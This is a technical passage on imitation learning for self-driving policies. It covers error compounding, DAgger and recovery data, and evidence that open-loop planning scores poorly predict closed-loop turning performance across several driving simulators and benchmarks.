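The quadratic bound treats $\varepsilon$ as fixed, but $\varepsilon$ depends on the training data, and each recording of a longer task contains more data. Let $\delta$ be the probability that the policy departs from the expert at least once in a run. Runs without a departure have the same cost as the expert's, so the extra cost is at most $T\delta$. The quadratic bound follows from the estimate $\delta\le T\varepsilon$, which can be far too high.

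Suppose the actions come from a short list, such as left, right and jump, the expert always makes the same choice in the same state, and one of $M$ candidate policies copies the expert perfectly. Training keeps any candidate that matches the expert throughout $n$ independent recorded runs. A candidate that departs in a share $\delta$ of runs passes this check with probability $(1-\delta)^n\le e^{-n\delta}$. With 95% probability, therefore, every candidate that passes has

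$$\delta\le\frac{\ln(M/0.05)}{n}$$

This formula does not include the length of the task. With a million candidates and 1,000 recorded minutes, $\delta$ is at most 1.7%, and the extra cost is at most about 10 steps out of 600.

Theorists proved much more general versions in 2024. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) summarises them as showing that a longer task need not hurt performance if developers train with the log loss, the usual loss for language models. This makes plain behaviour cloning, meaning supervised training on recordings of an expert, look much safer than the quadratic bound suggests.

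But steering angles are continuous. A network that outputs 2.31 degrees when the driver steered 2.30 has already departed from the expert, so $\delta$ is 100% for any realistic driving policy. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that the favourable results require a kind of accuracy that no learner can reach when an expert's actions are exact continuous values. The outcome then depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow.

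Let $x_t$ be the distance from the expert's path and $e$ a small new error at each step:

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+e$$

If $a=0.9$, the car corrects a tenth of its deviation at each step, and errors of 1 mm per step never add up to more than 1 cm. If $a=1.1$, the same errors put the car about 3 m off its path after six seconds. $a$ depends on both the vehicle and how the policy responds to being off course.

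Simchowitz and colleagues proved that recordings of an expert may not contain enough information for a model to learn how to correct its own errors. In their proof, the learner faces one of two systems, each with its own expert, and cannot tell from the recordings which one it faces. Each expert keeps its own system steady but would destabilise the other. Both systems settle down if left alone, so doing nothing would be safe, but it would not imitate the expert well. A policy that imitates well risks applying the wrong expert's corrections, and its errors then grow exponentially with the length of the task. In a simulation of such a case, applying no control eventually gave smaller errors than every learned policy they tested.

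This theorem applies only to policies that are smooth, ignore earlier steps and have no randomness beyond noise that does not depend on the state. A further theorem shows that if the system is unstable when left alone, every method that learns only from the expert's recordings has exponential error growth in some cases. Both theorems concern the hardest cases, so they don't imply that errors in ordinary driving grow this fast. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that behaviour cloning works with little compounding of errors if the expert's own runs are spread out enough for the data to include many slightly different states.

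Action chunking, a common practice in robotics, helps for a related reason. The policy outputs several actions at once, and the robot carries them out before the policy receives a new observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially in systems that are stable when left alone. In these systems, the policy's bad corrections cause the growth, and chunking makes those corrections less frequent. Robot arms often qualify, because a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards the position the policy outputs. The guarantee does not carry over to driving, because a car that points slightly the wrong way keeps drifting until someone steers.

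### DAgger

A policy trained by imitation can also fail less often if its training data include the states that its own mistakes lead to. In one early method, developers trained a separate policy for each time step. They trained the policy for step 1, let it act, trained the policy for step 2 in the states it reached, and so on. This method gives good performance guarantees, but at ten steps per second, a minute of driving would require 600 policies.

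DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, needs only one policy at a time. Ross and colleagues introduced it with the following steps:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the current policy act for several runs of $T$ steps. In some versions, the expert takes over at random steps with probability $\beta_i$, which shrinks from round to round.
3. For every state in these runs, ask the expert which action it would have taken there.
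4. Add these pairs of state and action to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2 for $N$ rounds, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The expert's answers in step 3 serve only as labels. If the policy drifts towards the kerb, it keeps drifting, and the expert labels each frame with the steering that would bring the car back.

The guarantee relies on a result about learning in rounds. Each round tests the current policy on the states it visits itself, and the next policy is the one that would have done best on all the tests so far. For certain losses, the average error of the successive policies then approaches $\varepsilon_N$, the error of the best single policy for all the rounds together. At least one policy must do as well as the average. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, some policy $\hat\pi$ in the sequence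 therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi}}[\ell(s,\hat\pi)]\le\varepsilon_N+O(1/T)$$

The left-hand side is the policy's error in its own states. To turn it into a cost, let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1)$$

If the expert can always undo a mistake within ten steps, $u$ is at most 10. With $\varepsilon_N=0.001$ and $T=600$, the main term is 6, compared with 360 in the earlier bound. On a cliff road, where a single wrong action can be impossible to undo, $u$ may be as large as the number of steps remaining, and the improvement disappears.

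This guarantee requires a strongly convex loss, which has a single bowl-shaped minimum, but the deep networks in modern driving policies do not have such a loss. It also does not limit the size of $\varepsilon_N$, which stays large if no available policy can reproduce the expert's actions from the sensor data.

DAgger needed far fewer rounds in experiments than in theory. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, Ross and colleagues had a simple linear controller steer around a track that floats in space, using a 25-by-19-pixel image. When the controller learned only from a human's laps, it kept falling off, and more laps didn't help. With DAgger and one new lap per round, it almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15, by which time it had about 15,000 labelled images. In Super Mario Bros., DAgger's best policy covered about 3,030 units per stage, out of roughly 4,250. It had learned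 to get free from obstacles because it got stuck in its early attempts, and those situations became training examples.

DAgger helped much less in a handwriting recognition test, where a program read words letter by letter with its previous guess as an extra input. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. In this task, a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input and doesn't affect the image of the next letter.

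### Experts for odd states

Step 3 is the difficult one in practice. Suppose developers run 15 rounds of 100 one-minute drives, with 10 decisions a second. The expert would have to provide 900,000 labels, many for situations that no competent driver would get into. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) notes that valid supervision of this kind is hard to obtain for driving at large scale.

Developers therefore often use a program as the expert. In a simulator, it can read the exact position of every vehicle and compute a safe path from almost anywhere. This creates a new problem when the program uses information the policy doesn't have. If the program brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the policy is trained to brake even though its camera image shows no reason to. It may learn to brake beside vans in general, or learn nothing from the example.

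In some states, moreover, no action is good. A model can learn little about driving well from labels collected while the car is sliding towards a wall one metre away.

*RoG-DAgger* (2026) is a recent version for driving that addresses both problems. It accounts for whether a situation is still solvable before calling on the expert, and it aligns the expert's field of view with the policy's. It also simulates the car's motion to check the expert's demonstrations before training on them. It consistently improved the closed-loop driving of SimLingo, the policy that followed the painted road in Fail2Drive, most clearly on long routes and in out-of-distribution situations.

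The method needs the CARLA simulator to show the policy the views its own actions lead to, so developers can't apply it directly to recordings of real traffic. Its expert also assumes that other road users won't react to the car over the next few moments, which can make the labels wrong when drivers negotiate with each other.

### Recovery data

Developers can create likely mistakes in advance so that they don't have to ask an expert about the policy's own mistakes. They put the car, or only its camera view, slightly off course and label the result with the correction that would bring the car back.

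Developers of early networks that steered from camera images also trained them on shifted views of the road. A camera mounted half a metre left of centre records the road roughly as the main camera would if the car had drifted half a metre to the left. The driver's real steering would be the wrong label for that image, so the developers changed the label to steer the car back to the centre. At 15 m/s, returning over two seconds requires heading about one degree to the right. Every ordinary drive therefore supplies examples of recovery, even though the driver never left the middle of the lane.

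The shifts cover only the deviations the developers thought of. For example, a camera shifted to the side does not show what happens when the car is also turning too fast. ChauffeurNet, a later driving network, learned from artificially disturbed drives. Guan and colleagues conclude from it that robustness depends on both the network's design and how the training data represent recovery.

Noise injection adds random disturbances to an expert's actions during recording, so the training data includes the expert's corrections. Zhang and colleagues proved that random noise of a fixed size can be enough to keep errors from growing exponentially, even in systems that are unstable when left alone, as long as the expert can recover from small disturbances. The noise pushes the system in the same directions in which the policy's errors would grow, so the recorded corrections are the ones the policy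 will need. The expert isn't needed after the recordings are made.

In simulation, sufficiently strong noise injection did about as well as DAgger and other iterative methods on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. On a humanoid, noise injection was more reliable, because poor early policies can lead DAgger to collect labels for states of little use. Learning from its own errors may therefore help a model less when its policy is bad, since those errors may be nothing like a good policy's.

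Deliberate disturbances are hard to arrange with a real car in traffic, so developers now often create them in simulators built from recorded drives, with mixed results. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *LaWanle* that recovery data enabled their policy to correct the deviations they had injected but did not improve the turns it drove by itself.

### Rollouts as training data

A rollout is a run in which the policy acts and the simulator shows it the consequences. Developers can now make rollouts from real recordings by reconstructing a street in three dimensions from the images and rendering what the camera would have seen from a slightly different position.

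RoaD uses such rollouts instead of the expert's labels, which are harder to obtain. It steers the rollouts towards the path the human driver took in the recording, then trains the policy on the result as if it were a demonstration. The policy visits states that differ somewhat from the human's, but it stays close enough that the human's path is still a sensible guide. The method needs no reward, and *Learning from Mistakes* classes it as supervised fine-tuning on expert-guided rollouts.

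The guidance also restricts what the policy can learn, because a rollout that always returns towards the human's path contains few of the large deviations the policy would reach on its own. The human's path can also be a poor label for what to do next, for example when the human swerved around a parked van but the policy has stopped behind it.

*OPTED* (2026) replaces the guidance with a teacher. The policy drives freely, and the teacher labels the states that the policy reaches. The teacher is a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning without rendered images. In each round, the current policy collects 32 new rollouts, and training uses only the latest 512, whereas DAgger keeps them all.

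The paper compared OPTED with further behaviour cloning and with RoaD-recovery, a variant of RoaD, giving each the same training budget. Both methods that trained on rollouts beat behaviour cloning, which is good evidence that the policy's own states matter and that extra training alone does not explain the gain. OPTED did best, raising the scene score of one policy, LTFv6, from 26.5 to 41.8 and that of another, VaVAM, from 3.9 to 37.1. The paper attributes OPTED's lead over RoaD-recovery to its unguided rollouts and better labels, since RoaD-recovery builds its labels with hand-written rules that often produce poor or unsafe driving. However, the comparison comes from OPTED's own developers. It also changes the rollouts and the labels together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

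The trained policies still drove badly. In a separate set of results, LTFv6's scene score rose from 25.1% to 32.2%, and its distance per infraction rose from 140 m to 210 m.

*Lao Siji* (2026) adapts the open-source driver-assistance software openpilot and shows how much work labeling can take. In each round, its developers let the policy drive once through every training scene and keep only the states before its first infraction. On one group of scenes, they also discard states more than 4 m from the recorded path. They then retrain from openpilot's original weights on everything collected so far.

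Openpilot's planned speed decayed towards zero when the model drove by itself. This probably happened because the model planned to go slowly whenever the car was already moving slowly, much as the planners on nuScenes extrapolated from the car's own motion. The developers therefore use a separate rule for speed, which raises the target speed to that of the human driver or of traffic going the same way whenever the car lags and has nothing to yield to. For states with no target path, training only penalises plans that bring the car within 0.3 m of a road edge or of another road user in its path.

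### Reinforcement learning in simulation

In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions and a program scores the results with a reward, so nobody has to specify the right action for an odd state. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* writes the objective as

$$\min_\theta\;-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_{\pi_\theta}}[R(\tau)]+\lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$$

$\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\tau$ for a sampled piece of driving and $R(\tau)$ for its reward, which might subtract points for collisions and add points for progress. The term $\Omega$ keeps the policy close to the version learned by imitation, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this constraint. If $\tau$ is a whole rollout, the expectation covers the states the policy reaches through its own actions, including those after a mistake. A rollout where the car drifts but returns to its lane gets a higher reward than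 one where it leaves the road, so training favours recovery even if no human demonstrated it.

*RAD* (2025) applied this to reconstructions made by Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a large number of small translucent blobs. The policy had the same amount of human driving data as the imitation-based methods it was compared with, and its collision rate was a third of theirs. The version without reinforcement learning often failed to avoid moving obstacles. The test used the same kind of reconstructed scenes as the training, so part of the gain could come from familiarity with the simulator.

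The main drawback of training on a reward is the number of rollouts it takes. DAgger gets a label for each state, but a reward may be a single number for a whole drive, so the program has to work out from many drives which actions deserved it. If the policy uses cameras, the simulator also has to render every view. At 10 frames a second, 32 rollouts of 20 seconds require 6,400 new images per camera, and the next version of the policy will need different ones. Developers can reduce this computation by giving the policy object positions instead of images, but that leaves out the visual errors a camera-based policy would make.

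The reward is also hard to write. Fixed rules can detect a collision or a car leaving the road, but according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, they often miss whether a lane change is natural or a driver yields at the right moment. A car may learn to stand still if its reward penalizes collisions heavily and gives little credit for progress.

### Scoring plans from recorded states

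Reinforcement learning doesn't always involve rollouts. According to Gao and colleagues, most further training of driving models after imitation still uses recorded states, including reinforcement learning for the models AutoVLA and Alpamayo-R1. The policy receives a recorded frame and proposes a path for the next few seconds, a program scores the path, and training moves on to another recorded frame. The objective is then

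$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[R(s,\tau)\big]$$

Scoring the policy's proposed path, instead of training it to copy the human's, can reward a good plan that differs from the human's, and the developers don't have to render anything. But the states still come from $d_{\pi^*}$, the distribution of states the human visits, as in an open-loop test. The policy loses points if it proposes a path that drifts towards the kerb, but it never learns from training what to do once it is beside the kerb.

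In the earlier example, such training can lower $\varepsilon$, the chance of a first mistake, but gives the policy little practice at recovering. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of making a first mistake at each step and, after a mistake, a 1% chance of recovering at each step. It then spends an average of about 46 steps a minute in error. Halving the chance of a first mistake lowers this to about 24. Raising the chance of recovery to 10% instead lowers it to about 6, even though the chance of a first mistake, and therefore the error rate on recorded states, stays the same.

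## Driving models that score near human level offline and fail simple turns

Developers still compare most driving policies by the plans they produce from recorded states, partly because a closed-loop run in CARLA takes hours per model and the results vary between runs. But this comparison is only useful if the policies with the best plans also drive best.

### What the scores measure

The simplest open-loop score is displacement error, the average distance between the planned path and the one the human drove. On nuScenes, planners without cameras did about as well on this score as the leading camera-based ones.

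*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that instead simulates what would happen to a car that followed the plan. The model receives sensor data from one recorded moment, with up to 1.5 seconds of history, and plans the next four seconds. A simulated car then follows the plan while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The model gets no new observations during those four seconds, so the test is still open-loop. The result is the PDM score (PDMS), named after a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model:

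$$\text{PDMS}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,C}{12}$$

- $NC$ (no collisions) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and otherwise 1.
- $DAC$ (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and otherwise 1.
- $EP$ (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what the rule-based planner could cover safely.
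- $TTC$ (time to collision) is 0 if the car comes too close to a collision and otherwise 1.
- $C$ (comfort) depends on acceleration and on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

A policy that waits behind a parked van where the human driver overtook it has a large displacement error, but it still scores 0.75 if it covers 40% of the possible distance and does nothing else wrong. A policy that follows the human's path to within 30 cm but runs off the road scores 0.

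A model's PDMS is the average of its scores on all the test scenes. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against calculating it by applying the formula to the average of each part. For UniAD, that would give 79.3 instead of the actual 83.4, probably because a plan that fails one check often fails others in the same scene.

The benchmark also excludes easy scenes. On the unfiltered recordings, a plan that held speed and direction constant scored 79%, and the human drivers scored 91%. The developers removed every scene where the constant-speed plan scored above 80% or the human scored below 80%. On the remaining scenes, the constant-speed plan scores 22% and the human 95%, so a plan can no longer score well by only extrapolating the car's own motion.

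A second version adds scenes in which the car is shifted or rotated (*Driving on Registers*, 2026). Its extended score adds driving direction and traffic lights as multipliers and includes lane keeping in the weighted average (*SparseDriveV2*, 2026). But the developers render the extra views in advance, so a model never sees a view that resulted from its own plan.

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, with 220 short routes and 44 kinds of interactive situation. Its driving score is

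$$DS=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}RC_i\prod_{j=1}^{m_i}p_{ij}$$

Here $RC_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes, and each of its $m_i$ infractions multiplies that by a penalty $p_{ij}$. The penalty is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores $100\times0.6\times0.7=42$.

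### Eight methods with both scores

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared these scores using results that other researchers had published. They used Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s ranks on the two tests,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation $\rho$ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite rankings. Lower displacement error is better, so $\rho$ would be −1 if it ranked methods perfectly by driving score. Wang and colleagues report −0.36 over seven methods, which is not significantly different from zero, but the seven pairs in their table give an even weaker correlation of −0.14. UniAD had the lowest displacement error of the seven, 0.73 m, and the second-worst driving score.

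PDMS did much better, with $\rho=0.90$ over eight methods. The collision and progress columns below are the averages of $NC$ and $EP$, in percent.

| Method | PDMS | Collision score | Progress score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
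| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

The two rankings order three of the 28 pairs of methods differently. SafeDrive comes third on PDMS but fifth on the driving score, behind VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, and DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2 swap first and second place. Among the five methods with the highest PDMS, the correlation is only 0.60.

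Progress was the best single predictor ($\rho=0.83$), well ahead of the collision score ($\rho=0.45$). Wang and colleagues infer that SafeDrive is too cautious and loses points in closed loop for driving too slowly. This explanation is doubtful because SafeDrive makes more progress on NAVSIM than either of the lower-ranked methods that overtake it. They also say that the Bench2Drive protocol behind these driving scores reports slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it. An older protocol does deduct points for slow driving, and Hydra-NeXt scores only 65.9 under it.

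With only eight methods, the correlation of 0.90 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.98, by a standard approximation. The interval for the correlation of −0.36 is about −0.88 to 0.54, so displacement error could be a fairly good predictor. The two correlations also come from mostly different methods and different protocols.

Nobody ran the models side by side for this study. The published scores may come from versions with different image networks or training data. Most of the driving scores also come from a single run, although repeated runs of one model can differ by about 5 points. *NAVSIM* reports that PDMS agreed better with closed-loop scores than displacement-based scores did, which gives PDMS some independent support. However, the planners in that experiment received the true positions of objects, so it did not test vision.

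### Larger models of one design

Open-loop results look more dependable when the models differ only in size. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained models of a single design on about 500,000 hours of human driving from the robotaxi company Waymo, where they work. As training computation $C$ increased, the loss on recordings fell along a power law. Failures in a closed-loop simulator fell in the same way, with a curve of the form

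$$\eta(C)=aC^{b}+K$$

where $\eta$ is the failure rate, $b$ is negative, and $K$ is a floor that more computation does not remove. A developer at Waymo could therefore use the loss on recordings to choose between two sizes of this model.

The simple model of ImageNet scores described earlier suggests why this may not work across designs. Results on two tests fall on a line if a single skill determines both. Models of one design may differ mainly in that skill, but two designs can plan equally well from situations a human driver reached and still differ in how well they recover from their own errors.

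*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that, even within one design, open-loop error followed a power law as training data grew but closed-loop performance did not. This result may differ from Waymo's because Waymo's models receive a description of the scene, with the positions of vehicles and road lines, instead of images. A small drift changes a few numbers in that description, whereas a camera-based policy has to interpret a view it may never have seen.

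### 269 ordinary turns

Scores averaged over whole routes can hide which manoeuvres a model has failed to learn. Gao and colleagues therefore tested one of the most basic manoeuvres, a left or right turn of about 90 degrees at a junction. Their benchmark, LaWanle, has 269 such turns from three simulators, HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey. All three reconstruct real streets from recordings and update the model's view according to how it drives.

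A turn counts as failed if the car leaves the road, causes a collision, doesn't take the turn, stalls, or never reaches the junction. Crossing a lane marking or running a red light doesn't count as a failure. The table gives the share of turns passed by each of six released models, a policy the researchers trained, and a replay of the recorded human drive. An asterisk marks the simulator on which a model's developers trained it or reported results.

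| Driver | PDMS | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13% | 38% | 54%* |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68%* |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | none | 66%* | 28% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54%* | 41% | 51% |
| The researchers' own policy | 88.5 | 76%* | 56% | 47% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.6 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

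(UniAD's PDMS belongs to a separate version trained for NAVSIM.)

Four of the released models (AutoVLA, DrivoR, WA-JEPA and garage) also have results for turns on NAVSIM, where 86% to 95% of their plans succeeded under a stricter rule that does penalise red lights. In closed loop, the same four passed 9% to 68% of the turns. DrivoR's PDMS is within a point of the human's, but it passed 13% of the turns on AlpaSim. garage has the lowest PDMS of the four but passed the most turns on two of the three simulators.

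Some of this gap comes from failures early in a drive. On Odyssey, the released models failed to reach between 16% and 40% of the turns, often because the simulator had already ended the drive after a mistake at an earlier junction. Every released model still scored below 50% when counting only the turns it reached. The human figures are, if anything, too low. On HUGSIM, the replayed car cannot react to vehicles that the simulator adds to the scene, and on Odyssey, it failed only when corners of the car were slightly outside the mapped road.

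NAVSIM's turns are also easier than they sound. In about half of the samples, the car is already turning when the model receives its one observation, and every model continues the motion. In samples from just before a turn, a plan that continues straight rarely leaves the road within four seconds, so it scores almost as well as a plan that turns. For instance, removing the route from garage's input lowered its extended NAVSIM score by less than half a point, but reduced its pass rate on closed-loop turns by 7 to 29 percentage points.

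Only about a tenth of the failures were at-fault collisions with vehicles. Far more often, the car left the road or hit something beside it. Most of the models drive well on straight road. DrivoR, WA-JEPA, garage and the researchers' own policy completed 87% to 91% of the straight stretches on Odyssey that were about as long as a turn, but only 33% to 56% of the turns.

### Four degrees at the junction

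The models plan the turns correctly from the human driver's states. In AlpaSim's junctions, garage's planned position two seconds ahead was more than a metre from the human's path on 2% to 3% of frames. When garage drove by itself, the figure was 12%. These figures roughly estimate its error under $d_{\pi^*}$ and $d_\pi$, respectively.

To find out where a drive goes wrong, Gao and colleagues started each HUGSIM turn in eight slightly different ways. In the first, the car started on the recorded path, 25 m before the junction. In six more, it started at the same distance but was shifted half a metre to either side, rotated three degrees either way, or moving 1 m/s faster or slower. In the eighth, it started 40 m before the junction.

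On 23% to 41% of the turns, most models passed from some starts and failed from others. For AutoVLA, this happened on 69% of the turns. The approach to the junction did not predict which drives would fail. Ten metres before the junction, four in five starts had a heading within two degrees of the starts that passed the same turn, yet two in five of these failed. The difference emerged inside the junction. When failing drives were paired with passing ones, the failing car was further off the human's heading in about half the pairs before the entry, but in 82% of them five metres past it.

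Because this pattern doesn't prove that heading errors cause the failures, the researchers took turns that a model had passed and rotated the car by 4° at the junction entry. garage then failed 3 of 17 turns, the researchers' own policy failed 5 of 27, and WA-JEPA failed 14 of 44. Shifting the car sideways by 5 cm caused a failure in only 1 of 176 runs. Geometry helps explain the difference, because a car that holds a heading 4° off for 10 m ends up 70 cm to one side, while a 5 cm shift does not grow.

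The first two models failed only when the car was rotated towards the inside of the turn, and WA-JEPA failed only when it was rotated towards the outside. The counts are small, especially for garage, but the three models evidently don't all have the same weakness.

A second experiment used turns that the models had failed. The researchers rotated each plan before it reached the program that steers the car, to cancel the car's heading error relative to the human's path. The typical correction was 0.7° on AlpaSim and 1.8° on Odyssey. As a control, they rotated plans by the same amount in a random direction.

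| Failed turns | Driven cleanly after correction | Driven cleanly with random direction |
|---|---|---|
| garage, AlpaSim | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Researchers' policy, AlpaSim | 9 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Three models, Odyssey | 20 of 42 | 1 of 42 |

The correction rescued 36 of 71 turns, and the control rescued only 3. A control was needed because any disturbance can change the outcome of a drive that fails narrowly. Correcting the car's sideways position as well rescued no additional turns overall. The method can't fix the problem on the road, where there is no human path for comparison, but it is strong evidence that many of these plans lacked a small rotation in the right direction.

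In the notation of the previous section, where a deviation $x_t$ becomes $ax_t$ at the next step, these models behave as if $a$ were below 1 on straight road and sometimes above 1 in a junction, where errors can then compound. But the first bad plan of a failed turn typically came 0.23 to 0.52 m from the human's path, closer than the 0.81 to 0.86 m typical of turns the models drove cleanly, so distance from the training data can't be the whole explanation.

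Tests did not support several other explanations. Giving the turn command earlier corrected only 2 of 39 failed turns, and garage's plans were no worse on rendered images than on real ones. Entry speed may still be a cause. When the researchers tested their own policy on 17 failed Odyssey turns, limiting the car to the human's speed corrected 5 of them, compared with 1 of 20 for a control.

### Models that barely use the turn command

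WA-JEPA and DrivoR often fail differently, by driving straight on. Both receive a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. At T-junctions, changing WA-JEPA's command from left to right altered its planned direction by less than one degree.

As with the robot policies that ignored their instructions, the rest of the input made the command almost redundant during training. In 78% of the turns in WA-JEPA's NAVSIM training data, the car's recent motion already shows that it is turning, and the images usually show where the road leads. When the researchers set the command to "straight" for 300 test turns, the model still followed the human's turn in 279 of them. At a junction where the road continues both ahead and to the side, the model needs the command to choose the direction, but its plan usually follows the road ahead.

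DrivoR uses the command mainly at low speed. Human drivers slow down before they turn, so in recordings the car is usually moving slowly just before a turn. On HUGSIM, DrivoR reached the turns it missed at a typical speed of 8.6 m/s, where the command had almost no effect on its plan. When Gao and colleagues gave it a false speed reading of 2 m/s on 110 missed turns, it turned on 63 of them and passed 33. When they actually slowed the car to 2.5 m/s, it turned on the same 63 but passed only 13, because it stalled or swung into the kerb. DrivoR therefore needed to use the command to pass these turns, but it often failed even when it did.

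### Training a lane-keeping model to turn

Gao and colleagues then tried to teach turning to openpilot's driving model, which its developers designed to stay in its lane. They froze the part that processes images and trained the layers after it, which hold 5% of the parameters. They first trained these layers offline on recorded human driving, then used DAgger in AlpaSim, where a program with access to the map labelled each state the policy reached with a path back to the human driver's trajectory.

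The pass rate on AlpaSim rose from 19% to 51% after the offline stage and to 76% after DAgger. It also rose on the two simulators not used for this training, from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM.

The DAgger stage also added rules for choosing the car's speed, which could have caused the gain. Without those rules, the overall AlpaSim score fell by 0.12 out of 1, but the pass rate for turns did not change measurably. Without the labels for the policy's own states, the pass rate for turns fell by 9 to 15 percentage points on each simulator. This is good evidence that training on its own states helped the policy turn, although these labels account for only part of the 25-point gain on AlpaSim.

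The transfer results need more caution. Of the 100 Odyssey scenes, 68 come from drives that the training data also covers, and the researchers' checks rule out a large advantage from this overlap but not a small one. Much of the policy's lead on Odyssey comes from reaching more junctions. On the 46 turns that every model reached, it passed 47% and ranked fifth of seven, though the differences are within the margin of error.

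Small heading errors had caused many failures, so the researchers gave the policy more practice at correcting them. They pushed the car off its line at junctions, labelled the path back and trained the policy further with these recovery data. They trained a control for equally long on the old data alone. After deliberate pushes, the policy trained with recovery data drove 23 of 27 turns cleanly, compared with 14 for the control. On turns without a push, it did no better than the control on any simulator, and its pass rate on HUGSIM was 17 percentage points lower.

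The retrained policy had learned a new shortcut from the recovery data. It corrected itself by following the route line in its input, which was accurate in AlpaSim but often runs outside the lane at corners on Odyssey. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the original policy had driven cleanly, the retrained policy drove 2 cleanly with Odyssey's route and 11 with an accurate one.

Shifting the route at random during training reduced this dependence, but most of the improvement on turns probably came from longer training. Two versions trained with shifted routes passed 8 and 9 percentage points more Odyssey turns than the policies they started from. The control, which was trained for longer without new data, gained 5 points, and neither version was measurably better than it. The randomised routes may still have a small benefit, because this control exists for only one of the three starting policies.

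### Each model does best on its home simulator

A high closed-loop score on one simulator may not carry over to another. The five models with an asterisk in the table passed an average of 64% of the turns on the simulator they were developed on and 36% on the other two. On AlpaSim, the three models developed on it passed 54% to 76%, and no other model passed more than 19%. Some developers never trained their models on the simulator's scenes, but they may still have picked the version that scored best on it.

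The program that turns a plan into steering also affects the result. When Gao and colleagues replaced Odyssey's program with one like AlpaSim's, their policy cleanly drove only 6 of the 12 turns it had driven cleanly before, but it completed 4 of the 14 turns on which it had run wide.

An overall closed-loop score can hide how well a model performs a particular manoeuvre, just as an open-loop score can. On HUGSIM, garage and WA-JEPA both score 0.46 out of 1, but garage passes 51% of the turns and WA-JEPA passes 68%. The overall score depends mostly on added traffic, and in a quarter of the scenarios one of the added vehicles steers into the car being tested. The replayed human drive scores 0.88 without added vehicles and 0.15 with them. HUGSIM's turns come from only 22 places, so most differences between models on turns are within the margin of error.

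### Steering by Bench2Drive's controller

*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more basic problem with Bench2Drive. Models such as UniAD and VAD output a path, and the benchmark's default controller converts it into steering. The controller calculates one angle towards a point on the model's path and another towards a point on the official route. It uses the route angle whenever that angle is smaller or the car is tracking its path badly. In some scenarios this replaced the model's steering in more than half of the frames, so the controller was correcting the drift that a closed-loop test should expose.

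Switching this off cut UniAD's driving score from 53.4 to 19.8 on a standard subset of ten routes, and UniAD no longer completed any route without an infraction. VAD's score on the same routes hardly changed (52.4 before and 52.5 after). A program that ignored all sensors, drove at 5 m/s and steered towards the route points scored 48.6, close to both models' original scores. Ten routes are a small sample, but UniAD's drop is too large for one or two unlucky routes to explain.

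This problem affects only models that use the default controller. Of the eight models Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested, those were UniAD and VAD. The problem does not by itself overturn the correlation with PDMS, because UniAD already had the lowest driving score in that comparison and a lower score would not change its rank.

The test software also created a covariate shift in the navigation data. The next route point was typically 4.9 m ahead of the car in the training data but 64.6 m ahead in UniAD's test runs. With the controller's interference still removed, moving the points closer raised UniAD's score from 19.8 to 26.1 and VAD's from 52.5 to 59.3.

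Bench2Drive's separate comfort score mainly measured how long a car stood still. The software divides each drive into one-second pieces and checks each for harsh movement. Because of several errors, including a confusion of degrees with radians, it marked almost any movement as uncomfortable, while a stationary car passed every check. Across eight models, the correlation between comfort score and time spent stationary was 0.97. It fell to 0.06 after the researchers corrected the errors and scored comfort by distance travelled.

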